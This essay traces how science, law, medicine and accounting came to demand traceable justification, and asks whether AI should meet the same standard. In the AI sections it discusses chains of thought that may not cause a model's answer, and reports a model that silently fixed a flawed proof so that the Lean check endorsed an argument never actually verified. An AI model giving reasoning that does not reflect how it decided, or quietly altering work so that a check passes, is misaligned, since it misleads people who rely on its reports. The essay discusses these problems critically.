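# Stated reasons and opaque judgement: how science, accounting, law and medicine came to require traceable justification, and whether AI should meet the same standard

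## What it means for a judgement to show its work

A traceable justification is a record of evidence and steps that lets another person check what supports a conclusion. Science, accounting, law and medicine all came to expect one for important judgements, though at different times, for different reasons and with large exceptions. An opaque judgement is a conclusion given without steps that others can inspect. People make opaque judgements as well as machines. A jury does so when it returns a one-word verdict. AI systems now read scans and score loan applications, and regulators, philosophers and engineers disagree over how much traceable justification these systems should have to provide. Part of the disagreement is about how much people have ever provided.

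Take a radiologist who looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and reads it as cancer. (Strictly, only a biopsy, the examination of a tissue sample, settles the matter.) She could report this in at least four ways. The shortest is the bare verdict:

> Highly suggestive of malignancy.

The phrase comes from BI-RADS, the standard American scheme for reporting breast images. US rules require every mammography report to include the category's wording but not its number, according to the American College of Radiology's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The number for this phrase is 5, which the reference wiki Radiopaedia's *Breast imaging-reporting and data system (BI-RADS)* defines as a probability of cancer above 95%. From the phrase alone, a reader can learn how sure the radiologist is, but not why.

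She could add her past accuracy (the figures are imaginary):

> Highly suggestive of malignancy. Of the last 200 mammograms on which this radiologist gave that assessment, biopsy found cancer in 192.

Validation means testing a method's conclusions against known outcomes, without regard to how it reaches them. A radiologist's track record shows how far to trust their readings in general, but not how they reached a conclusion about a particular breast, so the individual judgement remains opaque.

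Or she could give reasons:

> Highly suggestive of malignancy. The left breast contains a dense, irregular mass with a spiculated margin.

"Spiculated" means that sharp lines radiate from the mass, which is often a sign of malignancy (American College of Radiology, 2025). These are stated reasons, the grounds a decision-maker gives for a decision, whether or not they produced it. A colleague can at least see that they are the right kind of grounds. For this category, Radiopaedia's *Breast imaging-reporting and data system (BI-RADS) assessment category 5* requires any two of the following: a spiculated or irregular mass, high density, and fine linear or branching specks of calcium. But the colleague cannot tell from the report whether the mass really looks like that.

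For that she needs a record from which she could repeat each step:

> This is a routine screening mammogram of a patient with no symptoms. It includes two standard views of each breast and is compared with the mammogram from two years ago, whose images are attached. Breast density is scattered. The left breast has a 14 mm mass in the upper outer quadrant, 6 cm from the nipple, outlined on both attached views. The mass has an irregular shape, a spiculated margin and high density, and it was absent two years ago. It is highly suggestive of malignancy because it has at least two category 5 features. I recommend a biopsy.

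The layout follows the seven headings in the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025), which added "technique" to the mammography list. The outlines and attached images are more than is required under those headings. They let a colleague measure the mass, count the features and apply the rule. She can also check that it is a mass, because the College's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines a mass as something three-dimensional that appears in two different projections or on consecutive slices of a layered scan.

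Even this record cannot settle who is right if the colleague looks at the margin and sees no radiating lines. Seeing spiculation takes trained judgement, which is expert interpretation that people learn by experience and cannot fully write down as rules. The opposite ideal is mechanical objectivity, which means following fixed rules or instruments to keep personal judgement out. Counting the features in the full record is mechanical, but naming them still takes trained judgement.

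Experts can also judge correctly without being able to give a reason. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which radiologists and untrained observers viewed mammograms, either for half a second or for as long as they liked. The radiologists beat both chance and the untrained observers, though the signal was weak, and extra time did not consistently help. Some of the images came from women who developed cancer only later and contained no abnormality that anyone could locate, so a radiologist who correctly flagged one could not point to anything in it as the reason.

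### Cause, justification and record

Suppose the radiologist felt uneasy about the left breast within half a second, then looked closely, found the spiculated mass and wrote it down. The unease prompted the decision, the mass justifies it, and the report records only the mass. People ordinarily speak of "the reason for the diagnosis" without distinguishing what prompted it, what justifies it and what was written down.

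The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes between reasons that favour an act, reasons that motivate the agent, and reasons that merely explain what the agent did. In one of its examples, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it, but a corrupt minister may introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her speech to parliament will presumably be about obesity, and every sentence of it could be true. The speech would then be a good justification but low in faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons match what actually produced the decision.

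Some causes of belief are not reasons of any sort. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of what it takes to believe something for a reason, mentions a person whose beliefs come from a brain lesion. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them.

The harder cases are those in which a person has excellent evidence but misuses it. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, imagines jurors who have all heard the same evidence at the trial of a Mr Mansour. Miss Knowit thinks he is guilty because of the evidence. Miss Not thinks so because he looks suspicious. Miss Improper reasons from the evidence (he had a motive, he had threatened the victim, eyewitnesses place him at the scene, his fingerprints were on the weapon), but she takes it to show guilt because she read in tea leaves that it does. Turri is arguing against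 the common philosophical view that a belief is justified if a person has good reasons for it and bases it on them. Miss Improper meets both conditions, and her belief still looks unjustified, so the way she uses her reasons must matter too.

If each juror had to write down her grounds, Miss Improper could hand in the same list as the most careful person in the room. That perhaps matters little when deciding whether the verdict against Mansour should stand, since the list can be checked on its merits. But it matters a great deal when deciding whether to let her sit on another jury, because next time the tea leaves may lead her to a bad list.

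According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon and Newton thought that scientific method both produced knowledge and justified it. During the nineteenth century, philosophers began to separate these two roles. Many came to hold that an idea's merit depends only on how it fares when its consequences are tested, not on how anyone arrived at it.

Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, introduced the names still used for the two sides of this separation, the context of discovery and the context of justification. He observed that actual thinking is vague and skips steps; "the scientific genius has never felt bound to the narrow steps" of logic. He wanted the theory of knowledge to study instead a "rational reconstruction", which replaces the thinker's actual steps with justifiable ones that lead from the same starting point to the same conclusion.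 He illustrated the distinction with the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. Aufrecht (2010) reads Reichenbach's original version as contrasting a description of how scientists think with a description of their "cleaned-up" arguments. Later philosophers used the distinction to separate psychology from philosophy, and after Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) critics disputed whether the two can be separated this way.

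A published proof doesn't record how its author came to the idea, and hardly anyone minds, because readers can redo every step themselves. The radiologist's report is only partly like that. Readers who have the images can redo the measurement and the counting, but those who have only the text must take "spiculated" on trust, so for them, how the radiologist came to write the word is part of the evidence. The origins of a conclusion matter more as it depends more on judgement that its readers cannot redo.

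### What a trail is for

Whether a cleaned-up record is good enough also depends on what it is for. People usually use such records to find errors, let the affected person object, treat like cases alike, assign responsibility and teach. A record that serves one of these purposes well can be nearly useless for another.

*Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018) cites earlier studies in which screening mammography missed between 5% and 30% of cancers. When a radiologist misses a tumour, her report reads "Negative" and contains no faulty reasoning to catch, because she saw nothing. The mistake can be discovered only if the clinic kept the images and somebody later matches them to a diagnosis. Stated reasons help instead with false alarms whose grounds turn out to be wrong.

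A patient who wants to object needs far less material, in plainer words. An old surgical scar can look much like a spiculated tumour. A woman who is told exactly which area looks suspicious can point out that she had surgery there ten years ago, but a folder of unexplained images would give her nothing to dispute. A legal requirement for decision-makers to state the grounds of a decision to the people it affects is called a duty to give reasons.

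Treating like cases alike requires uniformity, which is an unusual thing to require of an explanation. Every radiologist has to use the same word for the same appearance across thousands of reports. The 2025 BI-RADS manual withdrew "microlobulated" as a description of a mass's margin on mammograms because people confused it with "lobulated", which describes shape. Such a margin is now called "indistinct". The change makes reports easier to compare, but it removes a detail that a patient's doctor might have liked to know.

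Assigning responsibility requires knowing who made the decision, when, and what information she had. An audit trail is the chain of records that lets an outsider trace a reported figure or decision back to its sources, and it need not contain any reasoning. An inquiry may need only a log showing that the radiologist signed the report an hour before the earlier mammogram arrived. A student would learn nothing from that log and needs worked examples, including the mistakes that a cleaned-up report omits, and a great many images. The BI-RADS manual increased its clinical images from 763 in 2013 to 923 in 2025.

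### A complete record that nobody understands

In the radiologist's case, more record meant more that a colleague could check. Neural networks break that connection.

A neural network that reads mammograms takes in each image as a long list of numbers, which record the brightness of each point. It multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the results to another layer, which does the same, until the last layer produces a probability of cancer. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts them, over many images with known diagnoses, until the outputs fit. A computer can log every operation, and anyone with the log could repeat them and get the same answer. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for this kind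 of system, in which every step is open to inspection.

If a network performs four billion multiplications on an image, a clerk doing one per second would need about 127 years to repeat them. But Peters sees a deeper problem in how the numbers interact. Each number's contribution depends on the values of a great many others, so people cannot trace the output back to particular factors and say what each one did. The radiologist's record includes the finding "spiculated margin", and a colleague can ask whether that is true. If a line in the log multiplies 0.31 by −1.7 to get −0.527, the colleague can confirm the product but learns nothing from it about whether the patient has cancer. Even if she repeated every step, she could not check what supports the conclusion, so the log is not a traceable justification.

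One option is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation behind each output. A very small example is the rule that puts a mammogram in category 5 if it has any two features from a short list. Applying the rule only requires counting to two, but a person or another system still has to recognise the features.

Another approach is to keep the complicated network and add a post hoc explanation, an account of the network's output that a separate method produces afterwards by approximating the network. Peters describes a well-known method, LIME, which alters the input a little at a time, measures how the output changes, and fits a short weighted list of factors that imitates the network for cases close to the one being explained. For a system that decides whether a patient has flu or food poisoning, it might produce "sneeze, headache, no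 fatigue, so flu". This reads like a doctor's reasons, but the network never used such a list. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Peters quotes, points out that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any shorter explanation is liable to be wrong about some cases.

Language models, neural networks that produce text, offer a third kind of account called a chain of thought, which is text the model writes before its answer. A model classifying a mammogram from a written description may first write that the mass is irregular, then that the margin is spiculated, then that two features suffice for category 5. Unlike a LIME list, this text exists before the answer and the model takes it as input when producing the answer, so it can help cause the answer. It may also have no effect on the answer, like Miss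 Improper's list of evidence, and it takes experiments to find out which is the case.

There are three views on how far AI systems should be required to justify their judgements to the people who rely on them. The first is that AI should leave a fuller record of how it reached a judgement than anyone asks of a person in the same job. The second is that an AI system and a radiologist, for example, should meet the same standard, whatever that standard is. The third is that tested accuracy can replace stated reasons, so a system with strong enough validation need only provide its verdict and its track record.

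## How science came to demand published methods, data and proofs

The mathematical proof is the oldest model of an argument that strangers can check. In the *Elements*, written in about 300 BC, Euclid starts with a short list of definitions and assumptions, and justifies each later step by these or by something he has already proved. In his first proposition, he builds a triangle with three equal sides on a line AB. He draws one circle centred on A that passes through B, and another centred on B that passes through A. He calls a point where they cross C. AC equals AB because both are radii of the circle around A, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the circle around B, so all three sides are equal. Readers can check each step themselves, so they don't have to trust Euclid.

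The first proof in Euclid's *Elements*, which uses two circles to construct an equilateral triangle, has a gap because none of Euclid's assumptions guarantees that the circles cross. He and his readers could see from the diagram that they did. Mathematicians only wrote out a full set of assumptions in the late nineteenth century.

### Witnesses who were not in the room

Few people see an experiment performed, and readers can't repeat it just by reading about it. Robert Boyle, a wealthy natural philosopher, therefore described his experiments at great length. His air pump, which Robert Hooke built for him, was a large glass globe with a piston underneath that drew out the air. Boyle's *New Experiments Physico-Mechanicall* (1660) describes 43 trials with it. In one, he enclosed a mercury barometer in the globe and pumped. The mercury fell almost to the level of the dish it stood in, as it should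 if air pressure had been holding it up. He named three well-known mathematicians, John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren, as witnesses. He also published failures. Two polished marble discs that cling together in ordinary air should have separated in the emptied globe but didn't, and Boyle suspected a leak.

In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer call Boyle's way of reporting experiments "virtual witnessing". He gave enough detail, with engravings, for absent readers to picture a trial and believe in it as if they had attended. Shapin and Schaffer think readers trusted him partly because he printed his failures, which made him seem unlikely to be hiding anything. Boyle also separated what happened from his guesses about why, so readers could accept the facts and still disagree about causes. This mattered in a country that had just come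 out of a civil war. His witnesses were gentlemen, whose word counted for more than that of the assistants who worked the pump.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected that the pump leaked, that the experimenters chose who could attend, and that watching a machine could never give the certainty of geometry. He had a point about access, because air pumps were expensive and unreliable. According to Shapin and Schaffer, nobody in the 1660s built a working one from Boyle's text without having seen one or getting help from someone who had. Boyle's readers could judge whether a trial sounded well conducted, but hardly any could repeat it, so most were still trusting Boyle, though they knew much more about the experiments behind his claims.

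### How much of the scientist belongs in the record

In *The Image of Objectivity*, Daston and Galison (1992) traced changing ideas of a faithful record through scientific atlases, the collections of reference images from which people in a field learn what a typical liver or fossil looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers aimed at truth to nature, which meant showing the underlying type rather than any one specimen, and they thought choosing what was typical was the whole point of their job. A review of the pair's later book *Objectivity* (American Scientist, 2008) gives the example of snowflakes, which eighteenth-century drawings show as symmetrical although photographs reveal that individual flakes never quite are.

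By the middle of the nineteenth century, scientists had begun to regard this kind of tidying as a temptation to resist, and their new ideal was mechanical objectivity. In 1878 the French physiologist E. J. Marey looked forward to a science of high-speed photographs and machine-drawn curves that would hardly need words. Daston and Galison found that scientists praised machines for having no theory that could bias the record. Photography alone didn't create this ideal. Instruments that scratched a line on a rotating drum served it equally well, and Francis Galton used photographs for the opposite purpose, overlaying portraits of different people to produce ethnic and social "types".

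Mechanical objectivity suited atlases badly. An atlas is supposed to teach people what to look for, and an author who refuses to interpret can't tell them which details matter. *Picturing Objectivity* (2006) dates the ideal's main period from 1830 to 1930, after which scientists made more room for intuition and expertise. Daston and Galison call this later ideal "trained judgement".

X-ray reading shows why judgement returned. An X-ray film is a highly mechanical record, but it flattens the body onto one plane, so a rib, a blood vessel and a tumour can overlap, and a harmless groove left in the skull by a blood vessel can look like a fracture. A sharper picture would still show the groove, so the reader has to know how healthy skulls vary. Schwarz and Golthamer's *Radiographic Atlas of the Human Skull* (1965), subtitled *Normal Variants and Pseudo-Lesions*, is devoted to this problem. Physics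 laboratories faced the same difficulty and trained their staff to interpret particle tracks in photographs.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi also used X-rays as an example. A medical student watches a patient's chest on a screen while a radiologist comments on it to his assistants. At first she sees a heart, ribs and a few blotches, and the experts seem to be making things up. After some weeks of looking and listening, she stops noticing the ribs and starts to see the lungs, with their scars and signs of disease. She heard the radiologist's words on the first day but had not yet learned what they referred to in the picture. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi wrote more generally that "we can know more than we can tell".

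That limits how much any published method can contain. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that none had succeeded from written sources alone, much as had happened with Boyle's pump. Polanyi's argument means that an expert who can't write out her rules is not necessarily guessing. It doesn't establish that any particular expert's judgement is sound, which somebody has to test separately.

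### A hundred psychology studies, repeated

By the late twentieth century, scientific journals expected every experimental paper to describe its methods so that others could repeat the work. Few people did, since journals preferred new findings. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies once each, all published in 2008 in three leading psychology journals. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, consulted the original authors, and recruited enough participants to have, on average, a 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported.

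Statistically significant results, which chance would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no effect, appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. Gilbert and colleagues (2016) objected that some of the replications differed greatly from the original studies, and that chance alone would make a fair number of true findings fail to replicate. But chance should have made roughly as many effects grow as shrink, and 82 of the 99 effects that the group could compare shrank. The differences between the studies may explain some of this shrinkage. A habit of publishing only studies that worked would also explain some of it, because luck tends to have exaggerated the effects in those studies.

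A description of methods can also be accurate and still mislead. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) ran a real experiment and used ordinary analytical choices to "show" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. They tried several measures and decided during the study when to stop collecting data. A report could truthfully describe their final analysis and leave out the others. Omitting failed attempts doesn't weaken a mathematical proof, but it hides part of the evidence in a statistical study, because a striking result means much less if it is the best of twenty.

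The remedy for this is preregistration, in which researchers lodge a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data. Medical journals had required something similar of clinical trials since 2005. The Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines (2015) offered journals in every field graded standards for preregistration and for sharing data, code and materials, and since 2023 the US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to file a data-sharing plan and follow it. (The historian Theodore Porter's general explanation of such rules is that experts adopt them when outsiders distrust their judgement.)

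The best evidence that such rules change anything comes from Registered Reports, papers that a journal accepts based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared them with ordinary psychology papers and found that 96% of the ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, against 44% of the Registered Reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas, but the gap is very large.

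Many researchers who promise to share their data do not. Gabelica and colleagues (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers that offered it on request, and received it for 7% of them. Some journals now enforce data sharing. In 2026, a psychology journal retracted a survey of 1,923 adults because its only author refused to give the editors the data (Retraction Watch, *‘Give this paper a good review’*).

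### Proofs too long for a referee

Computers brought these problems to mathematics, where a written proof had given readers everything they needed to check it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest one. They listed nearly 1,500 arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest, because a smaller one would also need five colours. So no map needs five colours. The calculations took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody could redo them by hand.

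The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that the computer proof of the four colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof, since belief in the theorem now rested partly on something like an experiment, running a machine and observing the result. William Thurston, a leading mathematician, explained mathematicians' unease about the proof differently. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that few people really doubted the theorem. They wanted to understand why it was true, which a long list of machine-checked cases didn't explain.

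In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a greengrocer's pile of oranges. The proof consisted of about 300 pages and some three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it. The journal published the written part in 2005.

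Hales wanted more than 99% certainty. He had already started a project to turn the whole argument into a formal proof, which spells out every inference in steps small enough for a computer to check, and he and his collaborators finished it in 2014. Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem in 2005, a few decades after it was first proved with a computer in a way that people could not check.

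### What Lean checks

The software that does this is called a proof assistant. The most prominent in current work is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early theorem-proving system from 2022. It includes a school-level example, which is to show that x − p = 2 − 2p when x is less than 2 and p is the absolute value of x − 2.

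The first step in the Lean proof is to show that the absolute value of x − 2 is −(x − 2), using a theorem from Lean's library that the absolute value of a negative number is minus that number. Lean will not apply the theorem without a proof that x − 2 is negative, so the next line calls a routine that derives this from x < 2. The proof then replaces the absolute value with p, which gives p = −(x − 2), and the same routine finishes the algebra. If the writer had forgotten to assume x < 2, Lean would have rejected the proof.

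Such routines can be complicated and may contain mistakes, so each one has to produce a complete formal proof, which a small central program, the kernel, checks. A reader then has to trust the kernel, but not the person or AI system that wrote the proof. She should also check whether the writer has added an assumption or used the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof.

Lean cannot check that a formal statement means what its author intended. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A user can prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. The proof is correct for Lean's subtraction, but anyone who reads it as ordinary subtraction will think a false statement has been proved.

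Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives the manuscript's length as 249 pages and reports a Lean certificate for each result. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can skip most of those pages and read the formal statements and the definitions they depend on.

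Lean can check only formal proofs, and until recently these took experts years to write. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly AI has changed this. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted it. By November Anthropic's researchers said they could do it in 30 hours.

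When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, the translation may differ from the original argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. The model returned a proof that Lean accepted, because it had used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

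Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a far more important proof. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and carries a million-dollar prize. It published a paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds a function by using four extra derivatives of its input, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code supports the theorem but doesn't check the written argument, though they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

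### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, while Quanta Magazine says that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

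OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company revised another 14. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

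Many of the papers are also hard to read. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician for the Australian Computer Society, describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He tried to read the paper and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, went through thirty in his own field. Seven of them interested him, and only one had a Lean proof.

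Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Psychologists made a similar demand after 2015, but for a different purpose. The model's failures on other problems don't weaken a correct proof, but they would help readers judge the model and decide how much to trust its next proof before anyone has checked it. OpenAI published the number of problems it had attempted, but according to Leech and colleagues, it supplied prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

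OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. The group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing time behind each result and to formalise proofs where possible. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group said its advice was not an endorsement and that publication was only a first step towards human understanding. The Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, but Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era.

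Human mathematicians have not always met the standard that some of these critics apply. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no single person had fully understood it. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalised the entire proof and had found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Referees had presumably read those papers and missed the errors.

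The gap between checking a proof and understanding it is widest in a result that OpenAI announced on 26 October. OpenAI says it shows that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. OpenAI asked five physicists to assess the claim, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem. They published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long, but had not released the 1,147-page written proof when they gave their verdict. They said that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

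Nobody can take in a million-line Lean proof or a log of a neural network's multiplications. But each step in the proof follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic, so if every step is valid, the theorem is true. A correct log shows only that the network produced its output.

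## How accounting exchanged professional discretion for audit trails

A stranger can check every sum in a merchant's ledger, as they could check a proof. But a ledger is also a log of events, and correct sums don't show that the goods were ever in the warehouse. Accountants and lawmakers gradually built an audit trail of invoices, contracts and stock counts to support the sums. Many accountants opposed parts of this, because each rule about what to record left less room for their own judgement.

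### One purchase, written down twice

Suppose a baker opens a shop with £1,000 of her own money and pays £540 in cash for flour. In double-entry bookkeeping, she records each event twice. She enters what the business received in the left-hand column, called "debit", and where it came from in the right-hand column, called "credit".

| Account | Debit (£) | Credit (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash (from the owner) | 1,000 | |
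| Owner's capital | | 1,000 |
| Flour | 540 | |
| Cash (to the miller) | | 540 |
| **Total** | **1,540** | **1,540** |

The two totals have to agree. If she miscopies the cash payment as £450, they differ by £90, and she knows there is a mistake somewhere. The size of the gap can help her identify it, since swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a difference divisible by nine. She can also check the ledger by counting the cash left in the drawer, which should come to £460. The miller should have recorded the same £540 as a sale, so anyone who sees both sets of books can compare them.

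The totals still agree if she forgets the purchase altogether, enters £450 on both sides, or records the flour as furniture. They also agree if her manager pockets the £540 and writes down a delivery of flour that never came. To catch him, somebody has to count the sacks or write to the miller.

The American telephone company WorldCom committed a fraud of this kind. Fees for using other companies' lines are an everyday expense and so reduce profit at once. In 2001 and early 2002, WorldCom instead recorded about $3.8 billion of these fees as long-lived assets, like buildings, whose cost a company spreads over many years. The books still balanced because every debit had a matching credit. The company's internal auditors uncovered the fraud after they asked for the paperwork behind the entries and nobody could produce any.

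Luca Pacioli, a Franciscan friar and mathematician, published the first printed description of double entry in 1494, in his textbook *Summa de arithmetica*. He said he was describing how Venetian merchants already worked, and Italian double-entry ledgers survive from around 1300, though people sometimes credit him with inventing the method. He told readers to add up the debits and the credits, and to look for the error if the totals differed. Books could pass this check and still mislead, and he complained about merchants who kept one set to show buyers and another to show sellers.

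### Actuaries, accountants and army engineers

An auditor can check cash by counting it, but most of a life insurance company's debts fall due decades later. To pay £100 in thirty years, a company that earns 3% a year on its investments must set aside about £41 today. One that earns 5% needs only about £23. An actuary, the specialist who makes these estimates, can therefore make the same company look sound or insolvent by assuming a different rate of interest. *Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, compares experts who persuaded the public to leave such choices to them with experts who failed to.

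Victorian actuaries kept their professional discretion for a while, even though life insurance was full of scandals. Of 47 companies that provisionally registered to sell it in 1845, none still existed in 1887, according to the Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004). Dickens gave the villain of *Martin Chuzzlewit* a fraudulent life insurer to run. When a parliamentary committee asked about the accuracy of insurers' financial reports in 1853, Samuel Ingall replied, "I think the best security is the character of the parties giving them," and William Farr assured the committee that "actuaries are gentlemen".

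According to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the government wanted standard accounting methods for insurers, but actuaries and accountants talked it out of the idea. They did so partly by arguing that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly, and they proposed informal, private understandings instead.

Their success didn't last. The Albert, a large life insurer, collapsed in 1869, and the following year Parliament required life insurers to file accounts and periodic reports by actuaries in a prescribed form. Actuaries could still choose their own assumptions, but they now had to disclose them. In 1874 The Spectator wrote that a government report based on these filings let "an ordinary man" choose an insurer intelligently for the first time.

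American accountants lost more of their discretion. In the 1920s and 1930s government regulators campaigned for standard categories in company accounts. Leading accountants replied that numbers alone never give readers enough information and often mislead them, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement, as Porter (1996) recounts in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*. They had a point, because a factory site that a company bought for $10,000 in 1905 might be worth $50,000 by 1935. An investor would rather know the current value, but only the purchase price appears on a receipt. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress created in 1934 after the stock market crash, pressed companies to keep using the purchase price. The profession eventually wrote uniform standards through its own board to stop the Commission from dictating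 them.

Porter also asks why auditors don't tell investors whether a company is healthy. Announcing that a client is close to bankruptcy is awkward for auditors, and if they praise a company that then fails, its investors may sue them. Regulators, too, preferred standard categories without commentary.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, went through something similar. It had long chosen projects under a relaxed system of patronage, helped by congressmen who wanted dams in their districts. A 1936 law then allowed flood-control projects only if the Corps found that their benefits exceeded their costs. Power companies and railways, which feared the competition, used congressional hearings to question the Corps' sampling methods and interest rates. The Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California.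 Under a presidential directive, the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits was to decide which agency got it, but each agency measured benefits in a way that favoured itself. The fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, officials worked out uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them.

### Porter's thesis and an objection to it

Porter concludes that explicit rules spread where a profession is weak and outsiders distrust it, not simply where rules give better answers. He describes an elite as people who may use their discretion on matters of public interest, and by that measure American accountants were not an elite. High-energy physicists excel at calculation but, according to the review of his book, rely heavily on personal assessments of one another. Porter places scientists' pursuit of mechanical objectivity with cameras and recording drums in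 the same history as tax codes and dam budgets.

Taxes are Porter's clearest example. Nobody has found a formula for a fair tax bill, and he grants that expert "accountant-kings", free to tell each citizen what to pay, might conceivably do better than the written rules. But their decisions would vary from place to place, and people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. The rules survive because taxpayers and officials can point to them, even though accountants spend their careers looking for loopholes in them.

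One critic, who has studied science done for regulators, accepts parts of this but thinks Porter makes quantification sound shallow. The critic argues that numbers can be subtle and can lead people to exercise more judgement rather than less. For example, a hypothetical dam costs $10 million and brings benefits of $600,000 a year indefinitely. At 5% interest those benefits are worth $12 million today, so the dam passes the 1936 test. At 7% they are worth about $8.6 million, and it fails. Choosing the rate takes judgement, even though dividing benefits by costs does not. An engineer who simply declares the dam worthwhile also weighs future benefits against present costs, but he does so implicitly, so a railway's lawyer has no written rate to cross-examine him about.

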